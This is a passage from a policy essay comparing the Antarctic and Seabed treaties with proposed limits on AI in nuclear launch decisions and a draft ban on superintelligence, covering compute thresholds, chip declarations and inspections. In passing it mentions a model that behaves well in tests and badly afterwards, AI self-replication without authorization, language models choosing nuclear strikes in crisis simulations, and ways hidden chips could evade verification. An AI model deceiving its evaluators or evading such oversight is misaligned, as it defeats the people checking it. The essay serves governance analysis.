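Coe and Vaynman express the transparency requirement as an inequality. Ignoring the discount for future payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat if

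[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. S is the amount the agreement saves the two sides, which is the most a cheat can lose. G is the gain from having the weapon rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side of the inequality is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

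Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 50, the temptation is 4, and the agreement holds only if the other side detects at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If it is worth 20, the temptation is 1, and the agreement holds without monitoring because a finished weapon becomes known anyway. If it is worth less than 10, trying costs more than the expected gain, so the state would not arm even without an agreement.

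The theory also explains why some agreements had no inspections. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 needed none for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, but Britain feared that they would discover how low its military stocks were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. One reason was that the office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.

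Antarctica fits the security requirement well because, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix, inspections there did not threaten the Soviet Union's other military capabilities. They also take the treaty as evidence that ideology was not the reason Moscow rejected inspections elsewhere.

The theory fits Antarctica badly in another respect, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm if there were no agreement. They set aside the opposite case as uninteresting, but it may describe Antarctica in 1959. Their model also assumes that each side knows how much the other would gain from the weapon, which leaves out the uncertainty that worried Dulles. Older work on the security dilemma, in which states arm because they cannot be sure of each other's aims, describes his position better.

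A right to enter installations on the seabed would have exposed American listening arrays. Observation from outside kept the arrays secret and still verified the ban well enough, but only because the few mines it might miss had little value. The superpowers had avoided this conflict between secrecy and verification in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree how to verify a ban on them.

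The seabed talks reversed the usual Cold War positions. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed society, and the Soviet Union normally refused them while the United States asked for more. In 1969, the Soviet Union proposed inspection and the United States refused because it had more equipment on the ocean floor. What each country had on the seabed mattered more than how open its society was. The Soviet offer may also have been insincere. Coe and Vaynman note that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that the Soviets would refuse.

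### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 kinds of weapon on two measures to find which technologies make this conflict between openness and security worse. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology has many uses, inspectors are more likely to learn about things the agreement does not cover.

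| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Fewest obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | States watch from outside or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspection and can usually tolerate it. Example: nuclear fuel production | Agreements mostly fail. Example: drones |

The conditions that make a ban acceptable can change as a technology develops. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what most of them were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any procedure for checking satellites. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed.

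Antarctic stations resemble nuclear plants in this scheme, because an outsider cannot easily tell what a runway or an antenna is for, but an inspector who looks closely learns little about a country's other forces. The inspector learns little because of the location, not the technology, since aircraft, ships and radios have many uses elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies rather than places, but they find that states sometimes make inspections safer by confining them to an area. After the Korean War, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at certain ports of entry. The Antarctic Treaty goes much further by confining inspectors to a continent far from the main forces of either superpower.

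The Seabed Treaty fits Vaynman and Volpe's category of technologies that are easy to tell apart but have many uses, since its parties rely on observation from outside. Their appendix lists military submarines in this category because submarines have many roles in navies. The treaty fits only partly, however, because it requires observers to tell nuclear weapons from conventional ones. Vaynman and Volpe's first measure, which is how easily military technology can be told from civilian, does not help with this because nuclear and conventional mines are both plainly military.

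Vaynman and Volpe also limit their study to weapons that states have put into operational use. They exclude weapons with little effect on modern military power, such as bayonets, because states have little reason to control them. Nuclear weapons on the seabed would be excluded because no state had deployed them, and perhaps also because they would have added little military power. Both theories are therefore better at explaining how states check a ban than why they would ban a weapon that nobody had deployed.

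### What other regions took from the Antarctic Treaty

Officials saw the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent from the start. Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told Congress that it set a precedent for disarmament and space law, and that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty while demanding verified arms control elsewhere. Musto also reports that diplomats and journalists credited the treaty with creating the confidence that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Because the superpowers had strong reasons of their own to want those agreements, this is weak evidence of the treaty's influence, and the wording of later treaties is better evidence.

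The Outer Space Treaty copied the Antarctic list of banned activities almost word for word, including military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. The list applies to the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to orbit. The United States also wanted unrestricted inspection. The Soviet Union objected on safety grounds and got a weaker rule, under which visits are reciprocal and need prior approval.

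The Seabed Treaty kept the Antarctic Treaty's idea of protecting an uninhabited area but dropped full demilitarization and the right of entry. In 1967, Latin American governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their densely populated region. Their diplomats dismissed the Antarctic precedent as a ban in an area "of eternal snow".

States thus copied the ban on nuclear weapons more readily than the ban on all military activity. None of these three agreements kept the right to inspect at any time without permission, which supports the view that the inspection states will accept depends on what else is at the site. Latin America shows that a nuclear ban can work in a region with cities and armies, as long as its governments do not want the weapons.

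### Why the Arctic never received the same treatment

MacDonald, writing in the *Arctic Yearbook* (2024), traces proposals for an Arctic zone free of nuclear weapons to the late 1950s and lists academic versions from 1964, 1981, 1984 and 2012. Governments have adopted none of them. This could be because, unlike in Antarctica, military forces in the Arctic are valuable and already deployed, and most of the region belongs to individual countries.

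A ban in the Arctic would require the United States and Russia to withdraw missile submarines that they rely on for deterrence. APLN's *A Nuclear Weapon Free Zone and the Pursuit of Cooperative Security* (2020) accepts this and argues that an Arctic zone should be a disarmament measure that helps to reduce the world's arsenals, not just move weapons elsewhere.

States can also reject a ban where no weapons are in place, because they value the option to bring them in later. In 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone covering the Nordic countries, none of which had nuclear weapons of its own. According to Science for Peace's *The history of the idea*, every Nordic government except Finland's rejected it as a threat to the balance between East and West. Norway and Denmark belonged to NATO, and the zone would have limited which weapons their allies could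 bring in during a war.

Concern about military advantage also helped defeat the next major Soviet proposal. In a speech at Murmansk in 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev called for a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe and limits on naval activity in the surrounding seas. Shepherd and Hettema write that Western governments thought the plan favoured the Soviet Union, and that the zone would not have covered the whole Arctic Ocean.

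Ownership is a further obstacle. The book *Polar Cousins* notes that only a small part of the Arctic Ocean and its seabed lies outside some form of national control. The Arctic states also lack a forum for such talks, since their main body for cooperation, the Arctic Council, is not allowed to discuss military matters. In the Ilulissat Declaration of 2008, five of them, including Russia and the United States, rejected the idea of a comprehensive new legal regime for the ocean.

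Even so, the Seabed Treaty already prohibits nuclear weapons on the Arctic ocean floor (Danish Institute for International Studies, or DIIS, 2010). The United States and Russia have therefore banned them from the bottom of an ocean where they keep the right to sail nuclear-armed submarines. The lower military value of seabed weapons can explain this more easily than ownership can, because coastal states have stronger rights over the seabed than over the water above it.

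### Conditions for an early ban

These judgements rest on a handful of regions, so even "strong" means strong for such a small sample.

- The states able to deploy the weapon expect little benefit from it. The evidence is strong, because they gave up seabed weapons but kept listening arrays and submarines.
- Checking compliance does not expose other military secrets. The evidence is strong: the superpowers accepted entry in Antarctica but not on the seabed.
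- The ban serves another purpose that its parties value. The evidence is strong for the truce over Antarctic claims and moderate for the superpowers' interests in the seabed talks.
- At least one government fears that a rival might deploy the weapon. The evidence is moderate, since American officials recorded this fear but had little sign of actual Soviet plans.
- Nobody has deployed the weapon in the area yet. The evidence is moderate, because the Arctic also differs in military value and ownership.
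- The area has a clear border. The evidence is weak, because the seabed's border was disputed and a simple line did not help the Arctic.
- Inspectors may enter sites. The evidence that this is necessary is weak. The United States insisted on it in Antarctica, but states accepted the Seabed Treaty without it.

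## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons is the proposed limit on AI that most resembles the two treaties. Like the Seabed Treaty, it would ban one narrow use that no government admits to having adopted, and leave related military uses alone. So far it exists only in national statements, a sentence the American and Chinese presidents agreed on, and UN resolutions, none of which legally binds a nuclear-armed state.

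### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, collects this and later statements. Two months earlier, Britain had said that political control would stay with people "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for using AI in those systems. The Trump administration kept the American policy and in May 2026 promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

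In a joint statement on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a white paper a year later, China said more generally that people must bear ultimate responsibility and keep the relevant weapons under human control.

Russia told the same treaty's 2026 conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. But it opposes including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, although Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. The fact sheet lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

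As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The United Nations votes

In 2025 Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders direct their nuclear forces. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates the vote to 6 November, but the committee had scheduled it for 31 October, and delegates were already explaining their votes on 3 November.

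The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China is not among the listed opponents, so it must have abstained.

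Three governments thus voted against a text that cited their own pledges. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than those pledges in some respects. It demands human control over whole command systems, urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this principle into practice, and presents these steps as interim measures until those powers eliminate their nuclear weapons. The American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" when explaining its vote against a broader resolution on military AI, and it may have had the same worry here.

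Yet when Mexico introduced the draft nuclear resolution, it said the text created no new mechanism or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that the sponsors had weakened it to win over nuclear powers that "still elected to turn their back" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). If those powers would not accept even the weakened text, they are unlikely to accept a treaty written by other countries. They may have to draft one themselves, as the superpowers did for the seabed.

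Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

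### From sensor data to launch

A launch decision is the last in a series of steps, and the pledges cover different parts of that series. Suppose an American satellite detects several sources of intense heat in another country.

1. **Sensor data.** Software separates the heat of rocket engines from fires and reflected sunlight. Radars may pick up the objects some minutes later.
2. **Warning.** Officers judge whether missiles are really on their way and alert their commanders.
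3. **Threat assessment.** Analysts estimate how many missiles there are, where they will land and what the attacker intends.
4. **Options.** Military staff prepare possible responses, with targets, weapons and likely casualties.
5. **Authorization.** The president alone decides, perhaps in less than ten minutes.
6. **Launch.** Crews confirm that the order is genuine and turn their keys.

AI is most likely to be in use already near the start of the chain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes this remark. The remark does not show that AI handles missile warnings, because the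 command also has other work and the commander did not specify which data. But AI that only sorts intelligence about foreign missile bases could still influence a threat assessment.

| Link | US–China statement, 2024 | US, British and French wording, 2022 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor data** | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Unclear |
| **Warning** | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
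| **Threat assessment** | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| **Options** | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| **Authorization** | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Launch** | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

The resolution does not mention early warning, so it is unclear about the first two links. The parties to the prohibition treaty did name early warning in December 2026. The 2022 wording is the broadest, but each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". A law that the US Congress passed in 2024 is narrower. It requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision but does not cover the information at the start of the chain.

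### When a person only approves

An AI system might report forty incoming missiles with high confidence, rank three responses and recommend the first. If the president, with six minutes to decide, approves it, a human has made the decision and the 2024 statement is satisfied. The American definition of "in the loop", which dates from 2012 and concerns weapons in general, requires a person to select and authorize specific targets. Approving a machine's list arguably meets that requirement too. Like a Poseidon resting on the seabed, this arrangement can comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

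Human control is meant to ensure that someone can notice when the machine is wrong. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. Petrov could overrule it because he had an independent reason to doubt it.

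AI could remove an officer's reasons to doubt a warning, even if the officer still reviews it. Suppose that satellites and radars each misread one ambiguous event in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same event only once in 10,000. If one AI model interprets both sets of data and makes the same mistake with each, the rate could be as high as one in a hundred, and the officer would still see two confirmations on the screen.

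Kimball argues that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. The president is better informed if staff use the minutes that AI saves to check the warning, but worse off than before if commanders expect a faster answer instead.

Some evidence suggests that AI advice on options could be dangerous. In a King's College London study, language models playing out international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses the study but argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats. A simulated crisis is weak evidence about a system that officers have tested for a particular job. No state has said that it lets a language model recommend nuclear strikes, but the Biden-Xi pledge would not prevent a state from doing so.

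Banning AI from every link in the chain would also rule out better software that might recognise sunlight on clouds instead of reporting a missile launch. Switzerland voted for the UN resolution but said the text should have made more of AI's potential to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also said the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities.

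A better rule would let AI analyse data but require that people can still judge the result. Officers would receive at least one source of warning that had not passed through the AI model, and they would have the time and authority to reject the model's conclusion. This rule is harder to write than one requiring "human control", but it would deal with the case of the president and the ranked list.

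### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated part of this chain long before modern AI. Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", went into service in 1985. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate with its missiles even if an American strike killed its leaders.

According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. It then checked its sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and tested whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions but got no response from the General Staff, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

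Soviet planners also considered a version with no crew, but rejected it. Perimeter therefore still required a person to authorize a launch, but a machine controlled when that person received the authority to do so. The system would probably satisfy Russia's 2026 statement, because the highest leaders decide in advance whether to activate it and people in the bunker make the final decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

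The system had a defensible purpose, because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate has less reason to launch on the first uncertain warning. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated nuclear chain of command. The United States keeps much of its force on submarines, which would probably survive a first strike, while Russia depends more on land-based missiles. A strict ban on automation would therefore hurt Russia more.

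Perimeter also weakens the claim that a ban on AI launch authority would be pure non-armament, because it already used automation at this link, though not AI. The Soviet government kept the system secret, and the Western public learned about it only in the 1990s, so the lack of any announced AI launch system today is limited evidence that none exists.

### What states could show one another

No nuclear power will open its command systems to foreign inspectors, because anyone who learned how launch orders are sent could learn how to block or forge them. Programmers could also change the software after an inspection, just as antennas in Antarctica could be changed after one. The parties would have to rely on weaker methods of verification.

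Declarations are the easiest option, and the UN resolution already urges states to publish their policies. A useful declaration would state, for each step toward a launch, where AI is used, who must agree before the next step, and what that person sees. Outsiders could compare the declaration with budgets, contracts and testimony to parliaments. This check would work better for the United States than for China or Russia, which publish less. Governments could also leave awkward questions blank, as many do in their reports on Antarctica.

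Governments could also exchange procedures in private. The Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in 2025 proposed two that states could compare. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes their call for more time to check information and for a "two-person rule" in any decision to use nuclear force. The two-person rule would change American practice, in which the president needs nobody's consent. A follow-up declaration in Rome in July 2026 builds on the Chicago text. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes the Chicago proposals as more specific.

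Russia and the United States have cooperated on warning data before. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with American ones in Colorado and watched data from American warning systems, in case computers that misread the date produced a false alarm. Later that year the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. A centre like this would let an officer with a strange alarm ask the other side about it before the alarm reached a president, without revealing how either side uses AI.

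A state could show a little more by staging a demonstration in a mock command post, where it would feed a false attack into its software and let foreign observers watch the process stop when an officer refused to continue. This would prove that such a system can wait for a person, but not that the real system does. Physical equipment would be more convincing than software. If a launch circuit closes only when someone turns a key by hand, an observer can see how it works, and replacing it across a whole missile force would take time. The observers would still have to trust that no second circuit bypassed the key.

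### Whether an unverified pledge is worth having

A promise that nobody can check may still hold if the parties have little reason to break it. Few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and a secret system that malfunctioned would endanger its owner first. Inside a government, officials can cite a public pledge when rejecting a contractor's proposal, and officers can cite it when objecting to a new procedure. A pledge may also calm rivals, as the seabed ban may have done.

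The Biological Weapons Convention is the main reason to doubt that such a pledge would hold. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a very large germ-weapons programme until the country's final years. Other governments suspected violations but could not prove them. The comparison is imperfect, because Soviet officials wanted those weapons, whereas most governments seem not to want automated launch. That could change if, for example, AI made submarines easier to find. A government might then fear losing its forces before anyone could decide to use them, which would give it a motive to break the pledge.

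An unverified pledge can also give false comfort about the rest of the decision chain. It is most credible at authorization, where governments already want a person in charge. It does much less to keep people in control of warning, assessment and options, where armed forces expect AI to be useful. The United States and China could start to address this, without letting each other into their command posts, by agreeing on what a person must know and how much time they must have for a decision to count as under human control.

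## Banning superintelligence before it is built

A ban on superintelligence would go further than a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions, because it would prohibit creating the technology for any purpose. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there would be nothing to dismantle. But several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, while no company ever made a comparable effort to put missiles on the seabed.

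### The proposals

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) on 22 September 2025, during a session of the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign gives examples on its website, such as a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorization, but does not endorse any particular limit. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached an agreement.

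A more specific statement, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but it did not explain how a ban would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap with a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

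Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. It would also require the United States to seek international agreements with the same aim, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

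Some of what the bill would ban may already exist. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate such research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, therefore concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. If so, the bill would partly be a disarmament measure and would meet the usual resistance to disarmament.

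In March, Sanders had proposed a simpler measure, a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt data center construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Such a freeze would be easy to check because building sites are visible from the air. But companies could keep training more capable models in their existing data centers.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the law to control how fast AI advances. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside them. Governments could also slow the most advanced development. A "speed limit" would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day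 version to itself, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. His company, Anthropic, sells AI, so a rule that lets it continue development suits its business, but he also says the company would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible.

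Scher and colleagues dispute the third reason. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue human values, so licensing would not make it safe to build. A waiting period helps only if tests during it can reveal that a model is dangerous. If a model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, the company would wait 90 days and then proceed.

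The plan is more likely to be adopted than a ban, although its chances may still be small. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei's first call to slow down, but that policymakers were divided. By December the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

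### The precedents that advocates and scholars use

The Antarctic and Seabed treaties play almost no part in this debate. The Global Call's list of precedents includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not the Antarctic or Seabed treaties. Sanders and Casar do not mention either one in their summary, and the October 2025 statement cites no treaties.

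The precedents Scher and colleagues cite for the articles of their draft come mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, but for its rules on amendment and withdrawal. Their example of banning a technology early is a protocol on laser weapons designed to blind people. They think its wording is too weak for AI because it does not stop anyone from building such a weapon by accident.

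In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas (2019) draws on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can push governments towards arms control. But Maas also expects complex military AI to have accidents that promises of human control will not prevent. In *Governing Dual-Use Technologies*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) studied export controls and agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Their lessons include the need for strong verification and for rules that can adapt as technology changes.

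These are sensible choices for a technology that many countries already use, but most of the treaties among them dealt with weapons that some states already had. The Antarctic and Seabed treaties are better evidence of whether states will give up something before anyone has it, so they are worth comparing with the draft agreement clause by clause.

| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Antarctic Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
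|---|---|---|---|
| **What the ban covers** | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | All military measures | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities specifically designed for them |
| **What states declare** | All but the smallest groups of AI chips, every 90 days | Expeditions, stations, and military personnel and equipment, in advance | Nothing |
| **Routine checks** | Constant monitoring inside declared data centers | Visits by any consultative party at any time | Observation from outside |
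| **Suspected sites** | Entry within 24 hours, if the United States and China both approve | The same right to visit, without a vote | Entry only by agreement |
| **Response to a breach** | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Negotiation, or a court case if every state involved agrees | Consultation, then the UN Security Council |
| **Leaving** | 12 months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its AI chips | Only through the amendment procedure | 3 months' notice |

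### A limit on training

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Article IV prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the developers use only methods on an approved list. Anyone may do smaller runs without permission.

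The draft's goal is non-armament, but its main rule would end a current practice, because companies already train models above the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. As precedents for a limit below current levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty and the START treaty on nuclear arsenals, both of which made states scrap weapons.

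A numerical limit avoids the need to prove intent. Under the two older treaties, the lawfulness of an antenna in Antarctica depends on its purpose, and that of a seabed structure on what its builder designed it for. Article II of the draft treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, so inspectors would need to prove only the size of the training run. But the rule also covers harmless work. A large medical model would need an exemption from the agreement's technical body, and the United States or China could veto that exemption.

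The number of operations is also only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The same amount of training also produces a more capable model each year, whereas the Antarctic boundary has stayed at 60° South since 1959. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Such a run would need no approval, although the authorities could lower the limits.

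Article VIII of the draft prohibits or controls research that would make training general-purpose AI much more efficient, as well as research into better AI chips. The Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, protects freedom of research and asks states to share their results. The research restrictions would be the hardest part of the draft to check, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a better training method, whereas a large training run needs a building full of equipment.

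### Finding the chips

The draft uses the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, as its unit of computing power. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and move them where necessary. They would then update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

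The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s working efficiently would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper limit. A hidden group of that size could therefore do a small run quickly, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. A data center with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in under three hours.

Large data centers are much easier to find than small ones. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Electricity use explains much of the difference. At 700 watts each, 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. Sixteen chips draw about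 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Sales records could help find the smaller groups, because few companies make the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the main processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could compare the chips sold with the chips declared. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 groups of 16.

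The timetable for the smallest groups also looks too optimistic. Article V gives governments 120 days to register everything above the limit, but an appendix to the draft expects them to register groups of about 16 chips only in the second year. Antarctic declarations are much simpler, yet many governments do not file them properly. Governments would have a stronger reason to comply with the chip rules, since an undeclared group of chips would be a serious breach.

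### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model, answer questions with an old one or simulate the weather, so finding a data center does not show what it is for, just as photographing a cylinder on the seabed does not show what is inside. Article VII would therefore put inspectors and cameras inside declared facilities. The inspectors would measure electricity use and data traffic, and could repeat some calculations to check whether the operator had described them honestly. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

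Inspectors could make checking easier by allowing only slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a large model required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one did, so slow connections would permit the use of existing models but make large training runs impractical. Researchers could weaken this safeguard by finding ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the draft limits research.

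*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten ways to verify compliance, from satellite images to devices built into chips, and how each could be evaded. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without any speculative new technology, although they would first need to develop and test the equipment. Scher and colleagues think that chips secure enough for remote monitoring may be years away, so the first inspectors would have to work on site.

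Constant inspection would be far more intrusive than anything in the two treaties, because data centers hold company secrets, private messages and intelligence files, while Antarctic stations hold few military secrets. To make the proposed agreement acceptable, its Article VII allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

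### Inspecting suspected sites

A party that suspects a hidden data center could ask for a challenge inspection. The state concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch it and search anyone who left. This might be fast enough to interrupt a banned run on 1,000 chips, which would take about twelve days. It would be too slow to interrupt a run on 100,000 chips, but a site of that size would be much harder to hide.

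A serious weakness of the procedure is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. An inspection needs the approval of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, and those two countries would be its only members at first. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

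American officials refused a similar arrangement for Antarctica in the 1950s, and each consultative party there can inspect without a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as their model, also makes an inspection harder to stop, because it goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the United States and China use their intelligence agencies to check on each other. The draft also offers protection and asylum to people who report violations. Such people could be valuable sources, because a secret project would need engineers, and some of them might be afraid of what they were building. But intelligence can only raise suspicion about a building that nobody is allowed to enter. A simple improvement would be to let either country inspect the other without a vote, up to the yearly limit.

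### Responding to a breach

If a party raises a concern, the accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the Seabed Treaty sets no deadlines. The Executive Council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the state give up its chips, or call for sanctions.

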